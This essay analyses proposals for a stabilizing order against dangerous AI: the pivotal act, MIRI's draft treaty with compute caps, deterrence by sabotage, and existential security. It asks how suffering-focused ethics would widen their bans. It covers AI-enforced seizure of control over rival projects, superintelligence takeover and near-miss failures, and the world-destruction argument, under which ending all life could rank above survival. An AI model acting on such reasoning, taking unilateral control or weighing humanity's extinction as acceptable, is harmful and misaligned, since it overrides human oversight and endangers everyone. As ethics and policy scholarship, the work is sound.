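# How suffering-focused values change what a stabilizing order must prohibit

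## Stabilizing orders, suffering risks, and what extinction-focused proposals ban

A stabilizing order is a lasting arrangement that prevents certain outcomes after very powerful AI becomes possible. It could be a treaty body, a coalition of states, or a single dominant authority. Interest in the idea comes mainly from people who expect superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly every cognitive task) and think one badly built system could kill everybody. If they are right, good conduct by most developers does not help much. Somebody has to stop the rest for as long as the technology stays dangerous.

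The order's enforcer is the body or system that makes its prohibitions effective. It might be a corps of inspectors backed by two governments, though some writers have a powerful AI in mind. The most centralized form is a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Few of the published proposals go that far.

People who agree about the danger of AI can still disagree about what a stabilizing order must forbid. The prohibitions in extinction-focused proposals are meant to prevent humanity from being killed or permanently disempowered. People who hold a suffering-focused view, which gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness or other goods, have reasons to also prohibit conflict between powerful agents, coercive threats, large-scale suffering, and certain ways of permanently fixing values or spreading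 into space. They have mostly published research agendas and priority rankings, with very little treaty text. Bans attributed to them are therefore usually inferred from their arguments, and it matters in each case whether an author proposed the ban or someone else inferred it.

### Existential catastrophe and s-risk

The older approach measures how badly the future could go by how much potential is lost. In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) similarly defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization or an unrecoverable dystopia. Under either definition, suffering counts only to the extent that it accompanies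 a loss of potential.

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. The usual definition comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor. They measure significance relative to the expected future suffering that present action can affect. They also criticize Bostrom's definition of existential risk for grouping events that end humanity with events that lead to vast suffering, when many value systems would rank the two very differently.

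The Center on Long-Term Risk paper gives the example of a future with 10^35 happy individuals, in which some event adds 10^25 unhappy ones. There would be only one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, so the future as a whole would look very good. But there would also be more than a thousand trillion times as many unhappy beings as there are people alive today. The paper classes the event as an s-risk but not an existential risk. A footnote allows that some potential went unused in a weak sense, since the future would have been even better if those 10^25 beings had been happy. A stabilizing order that protected only humanity's potential would have no grounds to interfere.

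A quick and painless extinction, by contrast, would be an existential catastrophe but would not by itself add suffering on this scale. A permanent global tyranny that tortured its subjects could be an existential catastrophe and also cause suffering on this scale, if it were large enough.

A definition of s-risk based on expected suffering is awkward to enforce. Inspectors can count computer chips, but to apply this definition they would have to judge whether an amount of suffering is significant relative to a forecast of all future suffering, and two honest inspectors with different forecasts would disagree. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, also points out that definitions of s-risk vary and that estimates of how likely s-risks are depend largely on which definition people use.

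Writers on s-risks sort them into three kinds by cause. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, takes the scheme from earlier work by Tobias Baumann:

- Incidental s-risks are side effects of some large project. A civilization spread across many stars might run its computations on minds that can suffer, or simulate evolution in detail, or seed planets with wildlife without a thought for the animals.
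- Agential s-risks involve suffering that somebody inflicts on purpose. A malevolent or vengeful ruler might get hold of powerful technology, or an AI might create suffering deliberately.
- Natural s-risks arise without any agent's action. The suffering of wild animals on Earth is the model, and the worry is that future civilizations could reduce something similar on a far larger scale and never get round to it.

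Prohibitions suit natural s-risks less well than the other two kinds. A treaty can forbid a practice or an attack, but addressing natural s-risks would require a duty to intervene, which is a much stranger provision.

### The pivotal act

The most drastic extinction-focused proposal is associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) summarizes the argument, which concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Yudkowsky guesses that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world with AGI, five others will have it too. On this argument, a careful leader who builds a safe AGI and stops there only delays extinction. The leader must therefore use the AGI for what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, a single very large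 task that prevents anyone else from building an unaligned AGI, one whose goals do not match what its makers intended.

Yudkowsky's stock example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips used to train AI. Yudkowsky does not advocate this. The example mildly overestimates the power a real pivotal act would take, and it stands in for real candidates that Yudkowsky considers too far outside acceptable opinion to discuss. Yudkowsky also argues in the essay that no weak pivotal act exists, because any system strong enough to stop a rival laboratory could also kill everybody if its builders got it wrong.

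Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, defines the term more broadly, as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. Enhancing human intelligence or copying researchers into fast-running computers could count. So could preventing all hostile superintelligences, preferably only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage. The entry treats a unified world government that monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case.

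As a stabilizing order, a pivotal act bans only other people's dangerous AGI. Whichever project gets there first enforces the ban through its own AI. In its fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) described a minimal aligned AGI ending the period of acute risk, followed by a stable period in which people build up the knowledge to choose a long-run future with good outcomes for "all sentient beings". MIRI also warned that anyone who hurried to lock in a particular vision of the best future would probably make catastrophic mistakes. The act is meant to give people time, and it leaves decisions about everything except dangerous AI to whoever uses that time.

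Yudkowsky's bar for success shows how little else the act has to secure. *AGI Ruin* would accept an AGI that performs the pivotal task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, and treats the alignment problem as solved if there are any survivors. He sets the bar this low partly to convey how bad the situation looks, but as a standard it depends only on how many people die, not on how the survivors live.

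The same body of work also discusses outcomes worse than extinction. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* is about AI whose results would be worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. If builders gave an AI an explicit function, V, that scored outcomes exactly as human values would, a single error that reversed the sign would make the AI pursue −V, the worst world by human lights. If the AI gave in to threats, a blackmailer could also use the lowest point of V to work out exactly what to threaten. The entry considers adding a decoy, an arbitrary event that the AI would rate as worse than anything people care about. It rejects the simple version because the AI would see that this rating was the only reason for anyone to cause the event, and would delete the rating. It favours keeping complete human values out of early systems and giving "dead"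 and "worse than dead" the same label.

This rule governs how to build the enforcer and prohibits nothing for anyone else. In a comment under the entry, a reader points out a drawback of the rule, which is that an AI that cannot tell death from something worse will be indifferent between them if circumstances ever force a choice. Such an AI could hardly police other people's cruelty either, since it would lack the concept.

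Critics of pivotal acts have mostly worried about the people who plan them. *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* argues that a team planning to shut down its competitors by force will come to distrust its own members and feel pressed to act before anyone can stop it, and so will act rashly, raising the risk of existential catastrophe. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* doubts that the first AGI could manage the clean technical feats in the standard example of a pivotal act. Instead, it would have to break into rival projects' software and then monitor the world, which might fail or escalate to nuclear war.

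The second essay nevertheless reaches a conclusion close to Yudkowsky's. If nobody acts, more and more actors will own AGI that obeys them, and each will have reason to strike first because the game has no second round in which to punish an attack. The result could be extinction or a permanent dystopia. The author hopes that the first governments to hold AGI will declare a moratorium on everybody else's and use their own to enforce it. The whole argument rests on the danger of war between AI-armed powers, but the proposed remedy is still a ban on AGI, with no separate ban on war.

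### The MIRI draft agreement

MIRI has moved on from this plan. According to its fundraising page (MIRI 2025), it worked mainly on technical research from 2000 to about 2022 and has since turned to warning about the race to superintelligence. Its most detailed proposal since then is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on the institute's Technical Governance Team. States would enforce the treaty, without needing an AI to perform any extraordinary task.

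Article I bars each party from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. It also bars activities that "materially advance" toward it, because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. The draft defines superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An AI that could not do this falls outside the central prohibition, no matter what other terrible things it could do. In practice the ban reaches further, because the draft presumes that anyone who trains AI without authorization and beyond the draft's limits is aiming at superintelligence.

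The limits apply to training compute, which the authors count in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer:

- Up to 10^22 FLOP, developers may train without approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP they must report the run in advance. American and Chinese inspectors, physically present at the facility, must both approve it in writing.
- Above 10^24 FLOP training is illegal. For further training of an existing model the ceiling is 10^23.

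The caps are below the training compute that was ordinary when Scher and colleagues wrote. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the legal maximum.

To make the caps enforceable, the draft requires owners to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, hardware worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so someone secretly training a model on the largest legal unmonitored cluster would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP at perfect efficiency, or four at a more realistic half efficiency. They could reach the lower cap for further training, 10^23 FLOP, in about five months at half efficiency.

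The draft also restricts research because hardware rules alone would not work for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could train it without inspection. So the draft bars work on more efficient training methods, decentralized training and better AI chips, among other things. Scher and colleagues say they dislike these research restrictions.

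A council that starts with the United States and China runs the arrangement by consensus, and a technical body under it tracks chips and carries out inspections. Article XII covers violators, including states that never signed. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), signatories may respond with sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans, and as a last resort with targeted cyber or military attacks on facilities that are developing superintelligence. Before using force, states must exhaust the alternatives unless there is an emergency. They must also limit collateral harm, explain themselves publicly, and stop when the offending activity stops. The council reviews each attack to judge whether it was necessary and proportionate.

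The agreement has no fixed term and should last, potentially for decades, until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest possible evidence of this: alignment researchers with years of demonstrated success, a consensus that their methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. A state may leave on twelve months' notice, during which the other states may ensure that it does not keep the means to build a superintelligence.

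For someone worried about suffering, the order's exit conditions are a weakness. DiGiovanni argues that aligning AI with human intentions is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks. An AI that does exactly what its owner wants will build a prison if a cruel owner wants one. If DiGiovanni is right, the order could meet every exit condition and dissolve just when the means for agential and incidental s-risks first became available.

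While the agreement lasts, people may keep using existing models, and the draft allows medical systems, self-driving cars and other narrow uses. Apart from the articles on enforcement, it has no rules about what states do to each other with the AI they already have. It also has no rules about how anyone treats AI systems or animals.

The authors cite the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, to show that states can ban a technology in advance. States justified that convention by the wish to spare soldiers and civilians unnecessary suffering, so a treaty that bans something because of suffering would at least have a precedent. The draft text uses the same legal form, but its preamble appeals instead to the deaths of all people and the end of human endeavour.

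### Deterrence and existential security

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that rival powers could hold each other back without a treaty. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the same MIRI team, analyses a similar arrangement called Threat of Sabotage, in which great powers threaten to sabotage any rival's AI project that they consider dangerous. They may sometimes have to carry out the threat, but the threat alone could be enough to keep everyone's AI below some danger threshold.

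Under this arrangement, each power polices the others without ordinary laws, and an action is effectively prohibited if a rival will not tolerate it. The arrangement lasts only as long as each side can see the other's project and intervene before it yields a decisive advantage. Barnett and Scher note that the leading projects must be secure enough to prevent theft by terrorists, yet vulnerable enough for a foreign government to monitor and sabotage. They also suspect that securing the ability to monitor and intervene may take so much cooperation that the result would resemble a treaty.

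This scheme is the hardest of the group to reconcile with a longer list of prohibitions because it works entirely through coercive threats. A coercive threat is a commitment to make things worse for another party unless that party concedes something. Banning such threats would mean either exempting the stabilizing order's own enforcement or giving up deterrence.

Ord's existential security is more a condition to aim for than a set of rules. Ord describes it as a place where existential risk is low and stays low. Humanity's long-term survival depends mostly on the risk staying low. At a steady risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average, a small fraction of what it might have. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on, the risks of all future centuries would add up to only about 10%, and the chance of never suffering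 an existential catastrophe would be slightly above 90%.

Reaching existential security requires getting out of immediate danger and then building lasting safeguards. Ord expects these safeguards to be changed norms and institutions, and does not name a single enforcer. A period of collective moral thinking, the long reflection, is supposed to follow. Existential security has no end date, because the risk has to stay low for as long as humanity exists. It does not regulate anything that keeps humanity's long-term potential intact, however unpleasant.

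| Proposal | What it bans | Enforcer | Means | Duration | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal act | Other projects' dangerous AGI | The first project with an AGI it can direct | Its own AGI | Until people know how to choose a long-run future | Everything else |
| MIRI draft agreement | Superintelligence, large training runs, some research | United States and China at first, with a technical body | Chip tracking, inspection, sanctions, force in the last resort | Possibly decades | Existing models, small runs, narrow systems |
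| Deterrence by sabotage | Whatever a rival power finds intolerable | Great powers, against each other | Sabotage and the threat of it | While each can see and reach the other's projects | AI below the danger line |
| Existential security | No fixed list; total existential risk must stay low | Norms and institutions | Many safeguards over time | Indefinite | Suffering that leaves potential intact |

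### Dystopia, war and lock-in

Ord differs from the others because his definition of existential catastrophe includes unrecoverable dystopia, so an order that delivered existential security would have to prevent a permanent global tyranny, even one whose subjects all lived to old age. The same tyranny would pass the test in *AGI Ruin*, which is whether anyone survives. The difference is easy to miss because, as the Center on Long-Term Risk paper notes, people often write "existential risk" when they mean extinction. Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats extinction as only one of several ways to define the term. The criticism that the mainstream cares only about survival is true of some proposals but not of Ord's.

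The remaining difference between Ord's list and a suffering-focused one is narrower and harder to dismiss as a misunderstanding. Ord's list doesn't cover the otherwise wonderful future with 10^25 unhappy beings, because that future is not a dystopia. His definition would also exclude an episode of enormous suffering from which civilization fully recovered, since the recovery would preserve its potential.

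MIRI's position is more complicated, because its choice of strategy takes war and lock-in into account. Its research agenda names four core risks: loss of control over AI, misuse, war between great powers, and lock-in. Lock-in generally means that values or institutions become fixed for a very long time. Barnett and Scher use the term for harmful values or conditions, for example under a stable global authoritarian regime. They rate several possible futures on each risk, using their own judgment and no formal model. A coordinated international halt scores low on the first three risks and medium on lock-in. A race by the United States to dominate AI scores high on everything except misuse. Sabotage between rivals scores high on war and medium on lock-in.

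The draft agreement, which would carry out such a halt, bans neither. MIRI presents it as a way to avert military conflict, reasoning that states afraid of a rival's superintelligence may attack, and that inspections and a dispute procedure give them an alternative. The agreement does not cover fighting with existing AI for any other reason, and Article XII permits a limited form of attack. The closest thing to a rule about conflict is in the suggested path to adoption, which is separate from the fifteen articles. There, the United States and China would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

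Scher and colleagues treat lock-in similarly. They concede that governments could abuse central control of chips and the tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course is worse. On that course, perhaps one to ten people would control the first aligned superintelligence, with little to stop them making their power permanent, whereas a halt at least gives everyone else time to build institutions. They add that world leaders may wish to require progress on the concentration of power before lifting the restrictions, but their proposal does not oblige governments to do so.

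The authors justify the ordering near the start of the paper by arguing that economic disruption, AI-driven war, misuse and police-state oppression could all be unprecedented catastrophes, but that humanity can probably survive them and probably would not survive misaligned superintelligence. If those claims are right and survival is the standard, a short list of prohibitions makes sense, since each extra one must be negotiated and verified in limited time. A suffering-focused critic can accept the factual claims and still reject the standard, because whether humanity survives a catastrophe does not settle how much suffering it contains or what comes after it.

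## How giving priority to suffering changes the ranking of futures

People who give priority to suffering disagree about whether a surviving civilization's happiness could make up for its misery, and some of their disagreements affect what a stabilizing order would have to ban.

### The family of suffering-focused views

Negative utilitarianism is the starkest of these views. In its classical form, the only aim is to minimize suffering, and happiness has no weight of its own. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, a reply to an essay by Toby Ord, disputes the claim that all academic philosophers reject it. Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist count themselves as "members of the negative utilitarian family", and Clark Wolf defends a related principle for decisions about population. These few examples show that the position is respectable,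 but not that it is common.

Milder views let happiness outweigh suffering, but only in much larger amounts. Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, guesses that a view must treat reducing extreme suffering as 100 or perhaps 1,000 times as important as creating optimized happiness before it clearly changes what people should work on. Such figures mean little without specifying which suffering and which happiness they compare, and presumably nobody alive has experienced the extreme of either. Other people think that beyond some intensity of suffering, no amount of happiness elsewhere can outweigh it. Philosophers call these views lexical, after the way dictionaries order words by their first letter, then by their second.

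The asymmetry is the claim that it is wrong to create a miserable person but that nobody has a duty to create a happy one. Many people find this obvious, but it is hard to turn into a consistent theory. If adding a person with a good life is neutral, and adding the same person with a better life is also neutral, then the two additions should be equally good, but the second is plainly better.

Minimal morality avoids the problem by giving up on a complete ranking of futures. In Gloor's sketch of such a position, moral philosophy only constrains what people may do, including when they create successors, and existing people otherwise shape the future according to their own goals. Minimal morality is the easiest of these views to translate into a treaty because it already consists of prohibitions.

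Gloor's distinction between downside-focused and upside-focused views does not match the divisions between these theories. In practice, a downside-focused view prioritizes making bad outcomes less likely over making very good ones more likely, and an upside-focused view does the reverse. Which view someone holds depends on their beliefs about the future as well as their values, so somebody who weighs happiness and suffering equally could still be downside-focused if they concluded that a very good future is almost unattainable. OscarD (2024), in *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures*, makes the same point with probability curves: people with identical values will choose different priorities if they assign different probabilities to possible futures.

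### Gloor's four futures

Gloor compares four scenarios, all of which last equally long:

- Business as usual: Earth remains the only known place with suffering, and things go on as they are. Some people live in extreme poverty, factory farms stay open and most wild animals die before they can reproduce.
- Astronomical suffering: a civilization spreads through space and its vast population lives badly. Nine beings in ten suffer at medium intensity, the tenth suffers strongly or unbearably, and there is little or no happiness.
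- Small paradise: suffering is gone and everyone is extremely happy, but only on Earth.
- Astronomical paradise: the same happy life extends over as many galaxies as possible.

Upside-focused and downside-focused people both rank astronomical suffering last, and differ mainly over the size of the gaps between futures. Upside-focused people see the largest gap between astronomical paradise and the other three futures, so a small paradise may not even look especially good to them. Downside-focused people see the largest gap between astronomical suffering and the rest. Someone with strongly downside-focused values might even prefer a small paradise to an astronomical one, because expansion could go wrong along the way.

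In Gloor's next example, 10% of possible futures are business as usual and 10% contain astronomical suffering. One project would turn every business-as-usual future into a paradise without suffering, while another would turn some of the astronomical-suffering futures into business as usual. Let the suffering in a business-as-usual future be 1 and the suffering in an astronomical one be N. The paradise project then reduces expected suffering by 0.1. Cutting the probability of astronomical suffering by one percentage point reduces expected suffering by 0.01 × (N − 1), which is more if N exceeds 11. If the astronomical future covered a billion planets, each with as much suffering as Earth under business as usual, that one percentage point would prevent about a hundred million times as much suffering as the paradise project.

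The example is a little unfair to upside-focused views because it leaves out astronomical paradise, the outcome their supporters would be hoping for. It also assumes a far higher chance of astronomical suffering than Gloor does. Gloor thinks scenarios that bad are very rare and expects most spacefaring futures to be mixed. Gloor estimates that a realistic near-paradise is about 40 times less likely than the whole range of spacefaring futures with much less happiness. That ratio does not give the odds of a good future against a bad one, since many futures in the larger group could still contain more happiness than misery.

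### A formula for the trade-off

A formula captures much of the disagreement. Let the value of a future be V = H − wS, where H is its total happiness, S is its total suffering and w is the weight given to suffering. Extinction counts as zero.

Suppose a future has n beings, of whom 99% are happy and 1% are miserable, and the misery is as intense as the happiness. Its value is 0.99n − 0.01wn, where w is the weight given to misery relative to happiness. This equals zero when w = 99, so the future is better than extinction if w is lower and worse if w is higher. In general, if a share p of the beings are miserable, the break-even weight is (1 − p)/p. If misery is k times as intense as happiness, the break-even weight is divided by k.

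| Share of beings in misery | Break-even weight at equal intensity |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 |
| 1 in 10 billion | about 10 billion |

The bottom row is the Center on Long-Term Risk's example of an s-risk in an otherwise happy future. Someone would have to give suffering enormous weight to prefer extinction to that future. A person can therefore want to prevent an s-risk without thinking that the future containing it is worse than extinction.

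The row for 1% matches what Gloor calls a flawed paradise. With w = 1, a flawed paradise is worth 98% as much as a flawless one of the same size. With w = 99 it is worth nothing, and with w = 1,000 it is about nine times as bad as the flawless paradise is good. Gloor describes the same shift without algebra, saying that upside-focused people place the flawed paradise near the top, weakly downside-focused people place it near business as usual, and strongly downside-focused people move it towards astronomical suffering.

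Probabilities work the same way as population shares. A gamble with a 99% chance of a flawless paradise and a 1% chance of an equally large future of pure misery also breaks even at w = 99. Someone with a weight of 100 would reject it.

The formula cannot represent a lexical view with any finite w. Under the asymmetry, the happiness of newly created people doesn't count toward H, so almost any large future with some misery in it comes out negative. Setting extinction at zero also ignores the people who would die. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* puts the number of premature deaths at 7.6 billion, which is a vast harm even if creating happy people has little or no value.

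### From weights to prohibitions

None of these authors derives a treaty from such a formula, so what follows is inference. Suppose a ban lowers expected suffering by b but also lowers expected happiness by c, because it rules out useful projects or enforcement is unpleasant. If the ban has no effect on survival, it is worth having when w is greater than c/b. For example, a ban that spared one being in a thousand from misery but reduced the future's happiness by 1% would be worth having if w were above about 10.

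Some bans on cruelty qualify even when w = 1. Forbidding people to torture digital minds for amusement would reduce happiness very little, and an ordinary utilitarian should want it. As w rises, bans that sacrifice more happiness also qualify, such as a ban on valuable research that carries a small risk of creating minds in pain. The suffering-focused list is longer mostly because people with suffering-focused values will give up more happiness to prevent each unit of suffering.

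By contrast, a ban that only makes survival more likely loses value as w grows. If it raises the probability of survival by a, its value is a(H − wS), where H and S are now the happiness and suffering expected in a surviving future. This value turns negative once w exceeds H/S, and the formula, taken literally, then implies that the ban should be removed from the list.

A ban remains justified, however much weight suffering is given, if what it forbids both destroys happiness and adds suffering. A catastrophic war could do both if the survivors rebuilt a crueller civilization. Uncontrolled superintelligence could too, if it would lead to more suffering than an empty universe would contain.

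An extinction-focused list can lead to the worse choice even without any special weight on suffering. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, gives an example in which terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everybody this century. A strong world government would cut that chance to zero, but would also make civilization more authoritarian and 5% less valuable for the rest of time. The government would therefore lower the expected value of the future from 99% to 95% of what it might be. Under a rule that counted only existential catastrophes, the government would still be the better choice. If part of the 5% were added misery, a higher w would make that choice even worse.

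### Why uncontrolled superintelligence stays banned

According to Gloor, people who can imagine futures worse than extinction still have reason to stop AI from causing extinction, because AI differs from other threats in what it leaves behind. A nuclear war or a pandemic sets technology back, while a superintelligence that kills everyone pushes it forward. Almost any goal gives the superintelligence a reason to gather resources and eventually spread through space. Unless its goals include concern for suffering, it will create suffering minds as a by-product whenever they are even slightly useful. In the formula, extinction by AI should therefore have its own S, which could be enormous, rather than count as zero.

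This argument is strong if the alternative is an empty universe, but weaker if it is a spacefaring human civilization, which would also create suffering. DiGiovanni very tentatively finds it plausible that an unaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans would. Gloor expects a superintelligence with compassionate goals to prevent most of the suffering an indifferent one would cause, but worries about near misses, in which an AI given almost the right goals turns out worse than an indifferent one. Gloor therefore rates alignment research as roughly neutral or slightly positive when researchers pay little attention to the worst failures, and strongly positive when they guard against them.

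A ban on superintelligence is easier to defend on these grounds than alignment research, because while the ban holds, it prevents both near misses and indifferent AIs. Gloor comes close to recommending a stabilizing order, though without proposing a treaty. One strategy in the essay is to begin with a low-impact AI that increases global stability and prevents arms races but doesn't contain a full specification of human values. Gloor also regards careful and cooperative AI policy as good from every perspective.

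A long halt would also be a small loss by the standards of people who want a large and happy future. Gloor quotes Bostrom's calculation that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. The halt that Scher and colleagues have in mind would last only decades, although today's factory farms would continue in the meantime.

### The dispute over preventing extinction

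Gloor is much more doubtful about preventing extinction from other causes. A pandemic or nuclear war that killed everyone would also remove the risk that humans spread suffering through space. But most such catastrophes would leave survivors, so Gloor asks how often they would only delay expansion and whether the rebuilt civilization would be better or worse than ours.

Gloor's answer to the first part is about 80–93%, reached after talking to researchers who had studied recovery, but without much independent work. Gloor thinks the rebuilt civilization would more likely than not be worse, but has little confidence in this. These are one person's judgements from 2018, in an essay last updated in July 2021. Gloor infers that preventing all biological and nuclear catastrophes would make space colonization 10–20% more likely. That looks too high as an overall figure, because it applies only where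 a catastrophe would otherwise have struck. If the chance of a catastrophe were 10%, full prevention would raise the probability of colonization by at most 2 percentage points.

Gloor tentatively concludes that preventing these catastrophes is unpromising and possibly harmful by downside-focused standards. Gloor is slightly more confident that measures that only make recovery from a collapse more likely are negative, before considering cooperation or moral uncertainty.

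Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, considered the same question and reached a more favourable answer, although projecting the present into space did not settle it. In their model of humans, farmed animals and wild animals, the future had positive value when they weighted each creature by its number of neurons, and negative value when they used the square root of that number, which gives small animals more weight.

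Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore rely more on what future people will want. Our descendants may share the values we would reach after long reflection, or may care about things we find neutral, but they are very unlikely to value exactly what we would abhor. With powerful technology, they would probably do more intentional good than intentional harm. The argument is weaker for unintended harm. Factory farming arose from a taste for meat, not a wish to hurt animals, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that similar side effects could outweigh the intended benefits.

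They give little weight to the popular argument that humanity should survive so that wiser descendants can decide whether to expand. In their model, keeping this option open is worth 0.07, on a scale where the future's value probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9. Like them, Gloor discounts the argument because descendants wise enough to call off a harmful expansion would probably have run it decently anyway, and the worst futures are controlled by agents who would never ask whether they should expand.

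Two of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's other arguments are aimed at pessimists. If humans vanish, aliens or a later species on Earth may colonize space instead, with worse results. And if the universe already contains suffering, humans might one day relieve it. DiGiovanni, writing from a suffering-focused position, accepts both possibilities but not the conclusion that human survival is therefore better. Let p be the probability that others colonize space after human extinction, and x the factor by which their colonization would be worse than ours. For somebody who thinks human colonization is bad, survival is the lesser evil only if x is greater than 1/p. If p is one in ten, colonization by others would have to be more than ten times as bad as ours. In their argument about relieving existing suffering, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assumed that future agents would spend 40 times as much on aims we would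 endorse on reflection as on directly opposed ones. DiGiovanni puts the ratio at 10 to 1 at most, which turns their estimate from positive to negative.

Neither side has good evidence for these ratios. The side benefits of preventing pandemics and nuclear wars are a better argument for a pessimist. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that these disasters are far more likely to wreck civilization than to end it, and that a wrecked civilization might rebuild with worse values or race recklessly towards AI. Work to prevent them also tends to promote peace and coordination. These benefits don't depend on the future being good on balance. DiGiovanni agrees that coordination is valuable, but replies that people who mainly want coordination should promote it directly.

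The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Even on the most sceptical moral view they could assemble, Brauner and Grosse-Holz find targeted work to prevent extinction neutral or unexciting, while preventing extinction by misaligned AI still looks positive. The dispute therefore matters less for a stabilizing order's central ban than for its supporting bans, such as one on engineered pathogens. Suffering-focused people can still support that ban because it would save lives and bring stability.

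*The Future Might Not Be So Great* points out that prioritizing extinction risk depends on assuming that human survival and interstellar colonization have highly positive expected value. One contributor to an online debate week recorded in *Discussion Thread* (2025) still judged the value of a surviving civilization to be positive, "but not robustly".

### Symmetry and the odds of a terrible future

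The case for a high w often begins with the observation that the worst pain seems much stronger than the greatest joy. *Beyond Existential Risk* offers an evolutionary explanation. A predator can end an animal's chances of reproducing within minutes, and nothing can improve those chances by as much in so short a time. Natural selection therefore favored a capacity for pain more intense than any joy. Minds with a different origin might be capable of joy as intense as their suffering.

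If that is right, it lowers k, the relative intensity of suffering, but does not change w. Someone can agree that engineered bliss would be as intense as agony and still hold that creating bliss is less morally urgent than preventing agony. Neuroscience will not settle this disagreement, because it is about value.

DiGiovanni gives an argument for going beyond any finite weight on suffering. Suppose one world contains only flawless lives, while a second contains a billion people in agony and an immense number of people whose lives are barely worth living. If the agony has intensity 1 and each barely good life has a value of 0.001, then at w = 1,000 the agony counts for −10^12, and 10^15 barely good lives cancel it. Adding more of them eventually makes the second world better than the flawless one. Arrhenius named this the Very Repugnant Conclusion, and a higher w only raises the number of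 lives required. A lexical view avoids this conclusion, but it prefers a mediocre world to a near-utopia with a minute chance of one unbearable experience, and no treaty could reduce that chance to zero.

People who don't consider themselves suffering-focused may have intuitions that lead in the same direction. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a common-sense utopia of a hundred billion free and very happy people. Few would gamble it away for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, which suggests that value levels off near that level. Disvalue does not seem to level off, since a hell ten times larger seems about ten times worse. Roughly 10^22 star systems are within reach, so if value has a ceiling near the common-sense utopia and disvalue has no floor, survival has negative expected value once the chance of the worst possible future exceeds about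 1 in 10^22. The paper treats this as a problem for the idea of a ceiling and does not recommend extinction. But the expected value of survival can turn negative with little explicit weighting of suffering.

The ranking then depends on the probability of very bad futures, for which there is hardly any data. Gloor argues that many separate routes lead to such futures, including indifference, conflict, economic competition and sadism, and that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. A few peaceful decades are also weak evidence of safety if a handful of rare disasters cause most of the harm in history. But listing the routes doesn't show how likely any of them is. OscarD suspects that these disagreements rest mostly on intuition and that people won't easily change each other's minds.

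The uncertainty makes it hard to decide how much to prohibit. Gloor writes that for a downside-focused person, reducing a probability from very small to extremely small is as important as it gets. A drafter who took this literally would have no clear point at which to stop adding bans, because one more could always slightly reduce the probability of an enormous loss.

### The world-destruction argument

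Once w exceeds H/S, the formula ranks extinction above survival. Critics have long objected to this. According to Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, the most common argument against negative utilitarianism is that anyone who could kill everyone or destroy the world would have a duty to do so. Governments asked to join a stabilizing order would have good reason to care whether its designers accepted such a duty.

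Knutsson answers that traditional utilitarianism faces a similar problem. Under that theory, it would be right to kill every person on Earth and replace them with new beings if total well-being would be even slightly greater. A critic who prefers traditional utilitarianism therefore has to explain why mass killing followed by replacement is so much easier to accept. The reply works against that critic, but it doesn't reassure someone who rejects both theories because both permit the killing.

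Another response is to repair the theory. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) changes negative utilitarianism's account of value, which had been purely about pleasure and pain. According to the commentary *On Matti Häyry's Exit Duty Generator*, this change is meant to ensure that the theory no longer implies that we should end the lives of some or all suffering people.

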